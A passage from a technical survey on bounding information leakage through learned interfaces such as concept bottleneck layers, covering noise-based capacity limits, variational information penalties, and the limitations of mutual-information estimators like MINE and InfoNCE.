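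Research in 2026 has focused on which rules allow shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules, with an example in which swapping the concepts 1 and 2 still satisfies every addition constraint. A rule with such a symmetry cannot fix its concepts. A rule without one may also fail to fix them, because merging several digits into one is not a symmetry and can still satisfy a rule. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) addresses exactly when the rules determine the concepts, a question that Takemura, Inoue and Nishino had left open.

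Bortolotti and colleagues' theorem is also relevant to leakage, but only for a model that fits perfectly. In such a model, every input with the same true concepts gets the same concept values with probability exactly 1, so the values can't carry any other information about the input. Trained networks don't fit perfectly, so their concept values can still carry extra information.

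## Noise and information penalties as limits on capacity

If a designer adds random noise between the encoder and the head, the head can no longer distinguish a concept score of 0.9500001 from one of 0.9500002, so less information gets through. Unlike rounding, noise lets the score vary smoothly, so the head can still use the encoder's confidence and gradients can still reach the encoder. The limit depends on how large the noise is compared with the range of the scores, and training can change both unless the designer fixes them.

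### The limit that noise sets

Suppose a unit sends a value x and the head receives y = x + n, where n is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance s. The information transmitted is I(x;y) = h(y) − h(y|x), where h is differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables.

For someone who knows x, only the noise remains uncertain, so h(y|x) equals the entropy of the noise, ½ log₂(2πes). Let P, the signal power, be the average of x². The noise is independent of x, so the average of y² is P + s. Among all variables with that average, a Gaussian has the highest entropy, ½ log₂(2πe(P + s)). Subtracting the first entropy from the second gives

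I(x;y) ≤ ½ log₂(1 + P/s).

A Gaussian signal reaches this value, so it is the channel's capacity when P is the only restriction.

If nothing restricts the signal power P, capacity has no limit. With a noise variance of 1, a signal of typical size 3 can carry 1.66 bits, one of size 30 can carry 4.9 bits, and one of size 3,000 can carry 11.6 bits. Each doubling of a large signal adds about one bit. Training can enlarge the signal by increasing the weights of the encoder's last layer, and the head can scale the result back down. Shrinking the noise has the same effect as enlarging the signal, so a designer has to fix both the signal size and the noise level.

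A unit limited to values between −3 and 3, with Gaussian noise of variance 1, has power of at most 9, so it can carry at most ½ log₂ 10 = 1.66 bits per use. *The Capacity Achieving Distribution for the Amplitude Constrained Additive Gaussian Channel* (2019) also derives a power limit from a peak limit. A yes/no label holds at most 1 bit, so this bound allows the unit to carry information beyond the label.

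The true capacity is somewhat below 1.66 bits, because no signal confined to this range is Gaussian. *Capacity Bounds for Discrete-Time, Amplitude-Constrained, Additive White Gaussian Noise Channels* (2015) gives tighter bounds, within 0.1 bits of capacity, and notes that the best signal under a peak limit takes only discrete values. For example, an encoder could send −3, 0 and 3 equally often. A head that rounds each noisy value to the nearest of the three would receive about 1.1 bits, which is more than a label can hold.

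Raising the noise variance to 3 would lower the bound to exactly 1 bit, but it would also make the label less reliable. If an encoder sent 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", the label would be misread about 4% of the time, and a head that rounds would receive only about 0.75 bits. Rounding the score before sending it allows a full bit with no misreadings, so noise is a less efficient limit than rounding for a yes/no concept. Noise is better suited to concepts with degrees, such as size.

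The limit applies to each unit at each use. If every unit has its own independent noise, 112 units confined to ±3 can carry at most 186 bits, while 112 hard concepts can carry at most 112. Over 50 time steps, with new values and new noise at each step, the units can carry up to 9,300 bits. If the encoder instead repeats the same values, the head can average n readings, which divides the noise variance by n. Averaging twelve readings raises the limit from 1.66 to 3.4 bits per unit.

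The noise must also be unknown to the receiver. A module with access to the random seed behind the noise, or to the values before the noise, could recover everything the encoder sent.

### A bound that training can lower

A designer can also add a penalty to the training loss for the information in a layer. Computing that information directly is hard. Mutual information is the average over inputs x of

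D(p(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where p(z|x) is the distribution of the noisy representation z for one input and p(z) is its distribution over all inputs. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log₂(p/q) over samples from p. It measures how far a distribution p is from another distribution q and is never negative. The difficulty is p(z), which mixes the encoder's distributions for every possible input.

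Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced p(z) with a fixed reference distribution r(z), such as a standard Gaussian. Since log₂(p(z|x)/r(z)) is the sum of log₂(p(z|x)/p(z)) and log₂(p(z)/r(z)), averaging over inputs and noise gives

average of D(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)) = I(z;x) + D(p(z) ‖ r(z)).

The last term cannot be negative, so the average divergence from the reference is at least as large as the mutual information. This is the variational bound, and it is easy to compute when both distributions are Gaussian.

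The average divergence from a reference distribution is an upper bound on the information a unit carries, and how tight the bound is depends on the reference. Suppose a unit sends 3 or −3 equally often with a noise variance of 1, so it carries just under 1 bit. The divergence from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 is 6.5 bits for either value. The divergence from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 10 is 1.66 bits, which is also the capacity of a Gaussian channel with the same signal and noise power.

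The two figures agree because, with that wider reference, no value between −3 and 3 has a divergence above 1.66 bits. The bound therefore holds however often the encoder uses each value. *An Improved Lower Bound on Cardinality of Support* (2025) describes this method, in which any fixed choice of output distribution gives an upper bound on capacity.

Like a VAE's encoder, Alemi and colleagues' encoder outputs a distribution and passes on a random sample from it. The training loss is the task loss plus β times the divergence. On MNIST digits, with a 256-dimensional bottleneck and β = 0.001, the network misclassified 1.13% of test images, compared with 1.38% for the same kind of network without the bottleneck.

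A digit label holds log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. When β rose above about 0.01, the layer held less than that and the error rate rose sharply. The best results came with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the upper bound on the layer's information was 10 to 100 bits. The true information may be lower, but the most accurate setting can evidently leave several times a label's information in the layer.

The encoder also controls its own noise. As β approached 0, the noise shrank toward 0 and the network became nearly deterministic. At intermediate values of β, predictions improved when the researchers averaged the classifier's outputs over 12 noisy samples of the layer for the same image. The noise therefore limits a receiver less when it can read the layer repeatedly.

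### Charging only for the surplus

A general penalty applies to all information about the input, including the concept. In a concept layer, the information to remove is I(z;x|c), which is what a unit z holds about the input beyond its concept c. Almudévar and colleagues argue that ordinary concept bottleneck losses do not penalise this extra information, so in the worst case a unit could encode the entire input and still satisfy them.

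Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, makes the reference depend on the label. For a yes/no concept, the reference is a Gaussian with variance 1, centred on 3 if the concept is present and on −3 if it is absent. By the same argument as before, the average divergence from this reference is at least I(z;x|c). The encoder's noise also has variance 1, so the divergence is 0.72 bits times the squared distance between the unit's mean and its target. The divergence is zero only if the mean depends only on the label.

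Noise and an information penalty together make small distortions nearly useless. In the earlier cat and dog example, the leaking encoder's scores of 0.96 and 0.94 correspond to logits of 3.18 and 2.75. With a noise variance of 1 on each logit, a head that compares the two logits would name the right animal only 62% of the time, and the distortion would add about 0.07 bits to the penalty.

Almudévar and colleagues tested for leakage by withholding some facts about each image, which they call nuisances, and measuring how well a classifier could predict them from the concept units. Their score is the information the units carry about a nuisance beyond what the true concepts reveal, divided by the nuisance's entropy. In Shapes3D, the set of computer-generated solids that Parisini and colleagues also used, the task was to name the shape. The concepts were the object's colour and size, and the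 nuisances were the floor and wall colours. They filtered the images so that concepts and nuisances together determine the shape. For the bird images, the concepts came from twelve attribute groups, and the attributes in the other groups were the nuisances.

| Model | Shapes3D: information about nuisances | Shapes3D: task accuracy | Birds: information about nuisances | Birds: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
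| Standard network | 45.5% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 18.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 2.5% | 100% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal, medium penalty | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On Shapes3D, the strongest penalty removed the measured leakage completely, and task accuracy fell from 100% to 30%. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this fall isn't a defect, because the concepts contain little information about the shape and the other models had been relying on information beyond the concepts. Two models that pass only binary concept values to the head also reached 29.7%, which supports their argument.

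In the row for the weak penalty, the model held only 2.5% of the information about the floor and wall colours but still named every shape correctly, which the concepts alone don't allow. The encoder has access to the shape in the picture, so it can encode the shape in the concept units without encoding the colours. A low score for the chosen nuisances therefore doesn't rule out leakage about the answer.

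The bird figures are less conclusive. The fall from 3.8% to 2.4% is not much larger than the standard deviations across runs, about 1 point. Even the standard network scored only 3.8%, probably because twelve groups of attributes already determine most of the others, so there was little left to leak.

The strength of the penalty may be another reason. Leakage lowers the task loss by at most the information that the units carry about the answer beyond the concepts, and it raises the penalty term by at least that amount times the penalty's weight. With a weight of 1, leakage therefore cannot reduce the total loss, and with a higher weight it increases it. The weights on Shapes3D were 1, 3 and 5, and accuracy collapsed at 3. On the birds they were 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, so even at the highest weight, a leaked bit that lowers the task loss by one bit may add as little as 0.3 bits to the penalty term.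 Almudévar and colleagues instead suggest that removing leakage completely is difficult on highly varied data and depends on how expressive the encoder network is.

The penalty also removed information that the task didn't require. On Shapes3D, the ordinary concept bottleneck held 20.6% of the information about the object's orientation, which is irrelevant to the answer, while all three minimal models held 0.0%. The ordinary model's result is what one would expect if a score records an input's position relative to a boundary.

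Interventions also become simpler, because a person can set a concept to "yes" using the known distribution centred on 3, whereas Koh and colleagues had to take a percentile from the training data. On the birds and on a set of small photographs, correcting many concepts could make an ordinary model less accurate. The minimal models with weak and medium penalties performed best under intervention, especially when people corrected only some of the concepts.

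### A penalty that improved accuracy

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, report a more favourable trade-off, with both accuracy and leakage improving. They add a penalty on the information between the input and the concept layer to six kinds of concept model, and test two variants of the penalty. The table shows their results for the jointly trained soft model on the bird dataset, using the variant that estimates the information directly. The impurity scores are the OIS and NIS described earlier, shown out of 100, and lower is better.

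| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| Concept accuracy | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| OIS, all concepts | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| NIS, all concepts | 66.3 | 62.3 |
| OIS, most predictive half of the concepts removed | 16.3 | 13.2 |

On aPY, a dataset of everyday objects, the same penalty raised accuracy from 79.7% to 86.0%. On animal photographs, the changes were small and went in both directions.

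The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Almudévar and colleagues chose concepts for Shapes3D that do not fully determine the answer, so any method that removes leakage has to lower accuracy. The full set of 112 bird concepts determines the species, so removing leakage need not lower accuracy, and a penalty can help by reducing overfitting, as it did for Alemi and colleagues' digit classifier. Almudévar and colleagues' weak penalty also raised bird accuracy slightly, from 77.6% to 78.3%.

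The two penalties also have different targets. Galliamov and colleagues reward information about the answer in the concept layer and penalize information about the input, with a weight β that they varied from 0.1 to 0.9. Because β is below 1, a leaked bit about the answer adds more to the reward than to the penalty. This may be why the penalty reduced the OIS by more than half with all concepts present, but by only about a fifth after the researchers removed the most predictive half, when leakage helps prediction most.

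There is also reason to doubt that the penalty works by limiting information. Galliamov and colleagues estimated how much information the concept layer held about the input, and in the soft joint model the estimate was higher with the penalty than without it. The penalty is meant to reduce this quantity, so it did not act as a limit on capacity in that model. They explain that the unpenalised model compresses too much and discards useful features, while the penalised one keeps what the task needs. In a concept model trained with interventions, the penalty lowered the estimate as intended.

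Changing β had almost no effect either. Bird accuracy stayed between 72.2% and 72.9% across all six values, and the researchers call this test inconclusive. None of the six values was 0, so the test cannot separate the effect of the penalty from the effects of the other changes. The penalised models have an extra layer that outputs a mean and a noise level for each concept, and the added noise could account for part of the gain.

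Training time affected accuracy more than the penalty did. The researchers trained the soft joint model for 100 passes over the data. With 1,000 passes, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 79.5% without the penalty, and to 81.0% with it. The leakage evidence rests on the OIS and NIS, which Parisini and colleagues found unreliable. Repeating this experiment with CTL, or with Almudévar and colleagues' nuisance test, would be more convincing.

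### Noise from dropout

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* used an earlier approach that added randomness inside the encoder by keeping dropout on at prediction time (Monte Carlo dropout). The encoder scores each input many times with different units switched off, and the head receives the average. This was meant to pass on real uncertainty about a concept without the position information that soft scores contain.

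The researchers tested this on synthetic two-dimensional points. In one dataset, the concept is easy to predict but carries no information about the answer, so an accuracy above 50% indicates leakage. In another, the concept is impossible to determine for points with one of the two answers, so uncertainty about the concept is legitimate evidence about the answer. The head was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the most common answer among the three most similar training points.

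| What the head receives | Uninformative concept | Informative doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded prediction | 49.5% | 51.9% |
| Average of rounded predictions under dropout | 49.7% | 95.2% |
| Soft score | 85.6% | 99.7% |
| Average of soft scores under dropout | 83.7% | 99.3% |

Averaging soft scores barely reduced the leakage, so random variation alone did little to limit it. Rounding each prediction before averaging kept accuracy at chance on the first dataset while still preserving most of the useful uncertainty on the second.

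The method works on the first dataset because most points lie far from the concept boundary. Dropout rarely changes which side they fall on, so the average is close to 0 or 1. Near the boundary, the share of "yes" predictions varies with a point's position, so the average can reveal where the point is. An average of 100 yes/no predictions has 101 possible values, so it could hold up to 6.7 bits. The paper's claim that these scores contain no leaked information therefore rests on results from its datasets, because the method itself guarantees only this upper limit.

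### Noisy messages between agents

Noise also appears in research on agents that learn to communicate. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) trained agents on cooperative games in which each agent sees only part of the situation. During training, the agents send real numbers, so gradients can flow from the receiver back to the sender and adjust its messages. After training, they may exchange only discrete messages.

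In training, a special unit adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each message and passes the result through a sigmoid. After training, it adds no noise and outputs 1 if the message is positive and 0 otherwise. Foerster and colleagues found that this amount of noise was essential for good performance.

The noise pushes the agents toward nearly binary signals. If a sender outputs 2, the noise makes the message negative 16% of the time. If it outputs 6, that happens about once in 740 messages. The sender therefore benefits from moving its messages away from 0, and the sigmoid turns nearly all large messages into values close to 0 or 1. A code that used intermediate values would be hard for the receiver to read in training and would fail completely when the unit started to round. Because the messages are nearly binary by the end of training, rounding them changes little.

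Later studies also use this idea. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the scores from which agents sample their symbols. At test time, the agents send only the highest-scoring symbol. *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning* (2023) compares Foerster and colleagues' unit with other ways of making messages discrete, including the straight-through estimator that codebook models use.

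The noise in these systems helps the agents learn a discrete code, but it doesn't set the limit on capacity. During training, message values can be arbitrarily large, so there is no fixed limit on the information they carry. After training, the unit rounds each message element, which limits it to 1 bit per step.

### Average costs and worst cases

A hard limit on capacity holds whatever the encoder has learned. A noisy unit has such a limit only if its signal is bounded, the encoder can't shrink the noise, and the noise stays on when the system is in use. A training penalty only discourages the encoder from transmitting more information on average. The table applies this distinction to the designs above.

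| Design | Signal | Noise | Hard limit per unit and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept rounded to 0 or 1 | Two values | None | 1 bit |
| Unit clipped to ±3 | Bounded | Variance 1, always on | 1.66 bits |
| Alemi and colleagues | Unbounded | Encoder sets the level | None |
| Almudévar and colleagues | Penalised but unbounded | Variance 1 | None |
| Galliamov and colleagues | Unbounded | Encoder sets the level | None |
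| Foerster and colleagues, in training | Unbounded | Standard deviation 2 | None |
| Foerster and colleagues, after training | Two values | None | 1 bit |

An average divergence of 0.1 bits per input is small for a layer with a nominal content of several bits. But a model with that average could have a divergence of 0 on 99% of inputs and 10 bits on the remaining 1%, which is about 118 photographs in the bird data. An evaluation that reports only the average would not distinguish this model from one that leaks 0.1 bits on every photograph.

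How much information a receiver can get from those 10 bits depends on the information it already has. If its own input shows that the case is one of the rare ones, 10 bits are enough for up to 1,024 messages. Otherwise, the message also has to indicate that the case is rare. For an event with a probability of 1%, that takes about 6.6 bits, which leaves 3.4 bits, or enough for about ten messages.

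Under Almudévar and colleagues' penalty, moving a single unit 3.7 away from its target adds 10 bits. For a bird with black wings, the unit's mean would be 6.7 instead of 3. A person who reads the score as a probability would see 99.9% instead of 95% and take both as "yes", but a head could easily distinguish the two. If the encoder did this on 1% of photographs, the average penalty would be 0.1 bits per photograph.

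The average also covers only the training data, so a penalty gives no assurance about an unusual input that training never included. The encoder's output for that input could be far outside the normal range, but a clipped unit with fixed noise can still carry no more than 1.66 bits.

Only small changes would give Almudévar and colleagues' design a hard limit. A designer could pass each mean through a function whose output stays between −3 and 3, and keep the noise on after training. The penalty would still reduce average leakage, and this bound would limit the worst case.

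For 112 units, however, that worst case is 186 bits, far more than the 7.6 bits that identify a species. Raising the noise variance to 9 would cut the limit to half a bit per unit, or 56 bits in total, but the head would then misread each concept about 16% of the time. Using fewer units lowers the limit without adding errors to the remaining concepts. Calculating these figures requires knowing the form and size of the noise. Otherwise, researchers have to estimate the information from samples, which is much harder to do reliably.

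## Why mutual information across a learned interface is hard to bound

Most learned interfaces have no built-in noise, so researchers estimate from examples how much information passes through them. Supporting a claim that an interface carries at most 20 bits requires an upper bound, but most neural estimators give lower bounds. A lower bound of 3 bits is consistent with a true value of 4 bits or 4,000.

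These methods train a network to find statistical dependence between the input and the interface values. They give a lower bound because the estimate leaves out any dependence the network misses. A low estimate can therefore mean that little information passes or that the network failed to find the dependence. The variational bound used as a training penalty gives an upper limit only for a noisy layer, because its value is infinite without noise.

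### Networks without noise

An ordinary network always produces the same activations for the same input. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains that the mutual information between the input and a layer is therefore infinite if the inputs and activations vary continuously. If the input comes from a finite set and the activation functions are strictly increasing, like the sigmoid, almost any choice of weights gives each input its own activations. The mutual information then equals the entropy of the input, whatever the network has learned.

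Over the 11,788 bird photographs, the mutual information between image and concept layer is 13.5 bits whether the layer has 112 soft concepts or one. It would also be the same for a faithful encoder and a leaking one. Making the layer narrower hardly helps, because the network can store information in arbitrarily fine variations of the remaining activations. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the real value is never infinite, but at 32 bits per number the problem remains.

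Researchers have obtained more informative figures by sorting activations into bins and measuring the information in the bin numbers. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) did this for a small network with 4,096 equally likely inputs, using 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. In its results, the layers first gained information about the input and then lost it over a long second phase.

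Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment and then replaced the tanh units, whose output stays between −1 and 1, with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The second phase disappeared. They explained the difference with a single unit that multiplies a Gaussian input by a weight. As the weight of a tanh unit grows, its outputs first spread over more bins and the measured information rises. When the weight is very large, nearly all outputs fall in the two bins nearest −1 and 1, and the measured information drops to about 1 bit. As the weight of a ReLU unit grows, the unit still outputs zero for half of its inputs but spreads the rest over a wider range, so the measured information keeps growing.

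The actual information was infinite in both units throughout. The estimates depend on the choice of bins, which are not part of the network. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the estimates for the original network approached 12 bits, the entropy of 4,096 equally likely inputs. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) instead fits the bins to the observed activity and reports that fixed bins consistently underestimate the loss of information. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review, notes that when the bins are wider than the gaps between clusters of activations, most points fall into one bin and the estimate is close to zero.

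Coarse bins can hide leakage completely. For a leaking score in the earlier OR example, two bins split at 0.5 give an estimate of 1 bit, the same as for the true label, while ten equal bins give the full 1.5 bits. Ten bins would still miss a leak in the third decimal place.

Adding noise only for the measurement has the same fault, because the head still receives the exact value. Goldfeld and colleagues therefore trained networks whose hidden units always add Gaussian noise. The information is then finite and roughly equals the logarithm of the number of activation clusters that remain distinguishable under the noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.1 left the number of errors on handwritten digits near 50, but a standard deviation of 0.5 raised it to about 2,200.

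Estimating the information still required many samples, because the number that any good estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of units in the layer. In one experiment, the team needed 4 billion samples for their theorem to guarantee an error of about 1.2 bits. They used 4 million after checking that more samples didn't change the result. That is reasonable for studying training, but it doesn't guarantee the estimate's accuracy.

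### Counting nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour estimator needs no bins or training. Given N pairs of an input x and an interface value z, it finds the distance from each pair to its k-th nearest neighbour, treating two pairs as near only if both their x values and their z values are near. It then counts the pairs within that distance around each pair in x alone (n_x) and in z alone (n_z).

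If x and z were independent, the share of pairs near a given pair in both variables would be the product of the shares near it in each, so k/N would be about (n_x/N)·(n_z/N). The logarithm of the ratio of the two sides, log₂(kN/(n_x·n_z)), measures how far the data depart from independence around that pair. With N = 1,000, k = 3 and n_x = n_z = 20, it is log₂ 7.5, or about 2.9 bits. The estimate is the average over all pairs, with a small correction for counting error.

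Neither count can be much smaller than k, so the estimate cannot exceed about log₂(N/k). For the bird photographs with k = 3, this limit is about 12 bits, even if the layer carries thousands of bits.

The method also assumes that near neighbours are close enough for the density to be roughly constant between them, which fails when the data have many dimensions. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, explain that if the finest feature of the distribution is a tenth as wide as the range of each variable, the number of samples has to be far above 10 to the power of the total number of dimensions. They note that traditional estimators often break down beyond about ten dimensions, counting x and z together. CTL and ICL stay within this range because they compare only one or two scores at a time, but the full layer of 112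 concepts does not.

### Training a critic

MINE and InfoNCE avoid measuring distances by training a network, the critic, to score pairs. MINE compares real pairs with shuffled ones, which combine an input with the interface value of a different input. If T(x,z) is the critic's score, the estimate is

average of T over real pairs − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs).

The result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. With exact averages, the formula never exceeds the true mutual information, and it equals it for the best critic. With a limited sample, the second average is unreliable because a few very large values of e^T can dominate it.

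Suppose the critic scores all 128 real pairs in a sample at 50 and all 128 shuffled pairs at 0. The estimate is 50 nats, or 72 bits. But if 1 in 128 shuffled pairs scores 50 in the long run, the correct value of the formula is ln 128 nats, or 7 bits. A sample of 128 shuffled pairs would contain no such pair 37% of the time. A critic trained to raise the estimate can exploit such sampling gaps, so in practice MINE can overestimate mutual information as well as underestimate it.

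InfoNCE takes K real pairs and asks the critic to match each x with its own z among the K candidates. The critic's scores become probabilities that sum to 1 over the candidates, and the estimate is

log₂ K + average of log₂(probability given to the correct z).

A probability is at most 1, so the second term is at most 0 and the estimate cannot exceed log₂ K. With 1,024 candidates, the limit is 10 bits, even if the critic never makes a mistake. This makes InfoNCE stable but useless for showing that an interface carries little information, since an estimate of 10 bits would mean only that the method had reached its maximum. Doubling the number of candidates raises the limit by one bit and quadruples the number of pairs to score.

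McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, compared these methods on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors whose mutual information they could calculate exactly. Each method received 128 pairs at each of 3,000 training steps. They also chose each method's settings to get as close as possible to the known correct value, which nobody could do for a real interface. The table gives their results converted to bits.

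| True information | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 13.5 | 7.0 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 49.9 | 7.0 | 150.3 |

The last column shows their own method, which fits one model to predict z without other information and another to predict z from x, then subtracts the second model's average loss from the first's. It was by far the most accurate, but it is not a bound, because each loss overestimates the corresponding entropy and the difference can therefore be too high or too low. On unrelated translation pairs, where the true value is zero, it gave −2.6 bits. The conditional-information score that Makonnen and colleagues use for leakage is also a difference between two classifiers' losses, so it can also err in either direction.

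### A limit on every lower bound

McAllester and Stratos proved that, without assumptions about the data, neither a better critic nor more careful training can solve the problem. Their result covers any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on the mutual information that holds with probability at least 0.99, whatever distribution the samples come from. For N of at least 50, the bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 0.96, even if the true mutual information is far larger. For a million samples, this limit is 32.6 nats, or 47 bits.

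The proof uses the same arithmetic as the birthday paradox. Mutual information between discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy of either one, so a guaranteed lower bound on the information is also a guaranteed lower bound on the entropy. Suppose a variable takes 10¹⁴ equally likely values and so has 46.5 bits of entropy. A million samples of it contain a repeated value only about 0.5% of the time. A variable with 1,000 bits of entropy would also produce a million different values. The pattern of repetitions doesn't distinguish the two variables, so a method that always gives a valid lower bound for the first can't give one above about 46.5 bits for the second. The full proof shows that any distribution has a counterpart like this, with limited entropy and nearly identical samples, and extends the result to continuous variables by dividing them into bins.

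A separate theorem covers the divergence between two distributions p and q when the method knows p exactly but has only samples from q. The limit is ln N, or about 20 bits for a million samples. If q is replaced with a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N, the divergence of p from this mixture is at most ln N. But at least a quarter of the time, N samples from the mixture include no draw from p and look exactly like samples from q. The theorem applies directly to MINE, which estimates a divergence. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the MINE paper's proof that a moderate number of samples is enough.

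These theorems limit how much information a test can prove is present. Proving that little is present is even harder if the interface's format doesn't limit message length. An encoder could leak nothing on all but one input in 100 million and send an enormous message on that one. A million samples would miss it 99% of the time. If the message could be arbitrarily long, it could add an arbitrarily large amount to the average leakage, so samples could not establish any finite upper bound. If the format does limit message length, it caps how much the unseen cases can add, and samples can help bound the leakage.

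### What a particular reader can extract

Mutual information includes everything that a reader could recover from the interface values, however much computation that takes. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from those values, measures less. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) defines this smaller quantity.

The definition of usable information starts with a class of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. For that class, the uncertainty about a variable Y is the lowest average −log₂ p that any predictor achieves, where p is the probability it gives to the correct value of Y. The usable information in Z about Y is how much this uncertainty falls when the predictors receive Z as input. If the class contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

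When the answer depends on whether two random-looking bits match, a linear classifier can extract no information about it from the bits, but a network with one hidden layer can recover it fully. Unlike ordinary mutual information, usable information can also increase with processing. For example, a module that compares the two bits and outputs the result makes the answer available to a later linear classifier.

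In the extreme case, an encoder could encrypt the information it leaks. Suppose it hid 128 bits about each photograph in the last digits of its concept scores, encrypted using the AES cipher with a secret key that the receiving module also had. For a given key, AES maps each 128-bit block to another 128-bit block one-to-one, so encryption would destroy no information, and the receiving module could decrypt the block to recover all 128 bits. But a probe trained without the key, on any realistic number of photographs, would do no better than guessing. MINE and InfoNCE would do no better, because their critics are also networks without the key.

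Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces a cipher, though CycleGAN's faint signals and the bird encoders trained from scratch are milder cases. A probe's success is good evidence that information is present, but its failure is evidence only about readers with similar abilities and training. A module trained jointly with the encoder may differ from the probe in both.

### Benchmarks and estimators from 2025 and 2026

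Recent work has made estimates much better in some conditions. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested critics on pairs of 500-dimensional vectors that shared 4 bits of information. A few hundred pairs were enough for an accurate estimate when this information came from ten underlying variables. With 100 variables, the critic recovered only part of the information from about 100,000 pairs, and when the information was spread over all 500 dimensions, the estimate stayed far below 4 bits. The number of underlying variables therefore mattered more than the dimension of the vectors.

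This is a serious limitation for a test of leakage. In the last case, each underlying variable contributed only 0.008 bits. An encoder that spread its extra information just as thinly over many units could produce a very low reading while passing on all 4 bits.

Their main practical contribution is a set of checks that can flag a bad estimate. The researcher splits the data into more and more parts, repeats the estimate on each part, and plots the results against the number of parts. If the points lie on a straight line, the researcher can extend it to estimate the value for unlimited data, with an error range. If they curve, the researcher should report a failure instead of a number. On pairs of noisy handwritten digits that shared only their label, the method gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, close to the true value of about 3.3. These checks can show that an estimate still depends on sample size,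 but not that the critic has missed a code it could never learn.

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, found that no type of estimator was best everywhere. They paired images so that each pair shared a known amount of information, through either the class label or brightness. One of the estimators they tested, MINDE, gradually adds noise to the data and trains networks to remove it, with and without knowledge of the other variable. It adds up the difference between the two results over all noise levels to estimate the mutual information. The table shows the errors in nats.

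| Estimator | Photo embeddings, 16 numbers (true value 2.3) | Photo embeddings, 512 numbers (true value 2.3) | Raw digits, 784 pixels (true value 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.00 | Too slow | Too slow |
| MINE | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.30 |
| InfoNCE | 0.01 | 0.03 | Too slow |
| MINDE, conditional version | 0.12 | Unstable | 0.93 |
| MINDE, joint version | 6.50 | Unstable | Unstable |

The embeddings came from a network that had already learned to extract the relevant features. On raw colour photographs, the critic methods failed completely. The joint version of MINDE erred in the opposite direction, by about 4 nats, on 16-number embeddings that shared no information.

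On synthetic data with 64 dimensions per variable, MINDE did better than the critics at large values of mutual information, but its estimates depended on how the data were expressed. It recovered about 100 of 128 nats for correlated Gaussian variables, but only 50 after a transformation that made each variable uniform without changing the true mutual information. Converting a logit to a probability is the same kind of transformation, so the estimate for a concept layer could depend heavily on which of the two the researcher measures.

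MINDE also has a bias that matters for soft concept scores. Its networks never train on completely noise-free data, so the method misses information held in very fine differences, which is where an encoder has the most unused capacity. Stopping at a lower noise level recovers more of this information but requires more samples.

*FMMI* (2025) estimates mutual information by learning a continuous transformation from shuffled pairs to real ones. Its error depends on how well it learns the transformation and on how sharply the true distributions vary. Nobody can check that sharpness in advance for an interface whose possible codes are unknown.

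### Limits that come from the design

A designer can prove an upper limit when the number of values a channel can take, or its noise, is known from its design. The earlier limits of 112 bits for the hard bird concepts and 186 bits for clipped units with fixed noise were derived this way. They require no samples and hold for any receiver.

Samples can tighten the upper bound on the information in a discrete channel, because entropy is much easier to bound from above than from below. The information that a list of concepts holds about the image is at most the entropy of the list, which is at most the average log loss of any model that predicts the list. McAllester and Stratos point out that this loss can be estimated reliably from a sample if it has a maximum. With N examples, the margin of error at 99% confidence is the maximum loss times √(ln 200/(2N)).

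A designer could use a very simple probability model of the 112 bird concepts that splits half of its probability equally among the 200 correct species lists and spreads the other half evenly over all 2¹¹² patterns. The loss is 8.6 bits for a correct list and at most 113 for any other pattern. If the encoder gets the whole list right on 68% of held-out photographs, as Havasi and colleagues' hard model did, the average loss is at most about 42 bits. With 5,000 held-out photographs, the margin for sampling error is 2.6 bits, so the layer carries at most about 45 bits on average. A model that gave more probability to lists with one or two mistakes would lower this bound. The bound holds only if the designer fixes the model before looking at these photographs.

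The same calculation barely tightens the bound for soft concepts. A simple model cannot predict the last digits of a 32-bit score, so the average loss stays in the thousands of bits, close to the 3,360 that the format allows. To get a tighter bound, the designer would have to round the scores first and pass only the rounded values to the receiving module.

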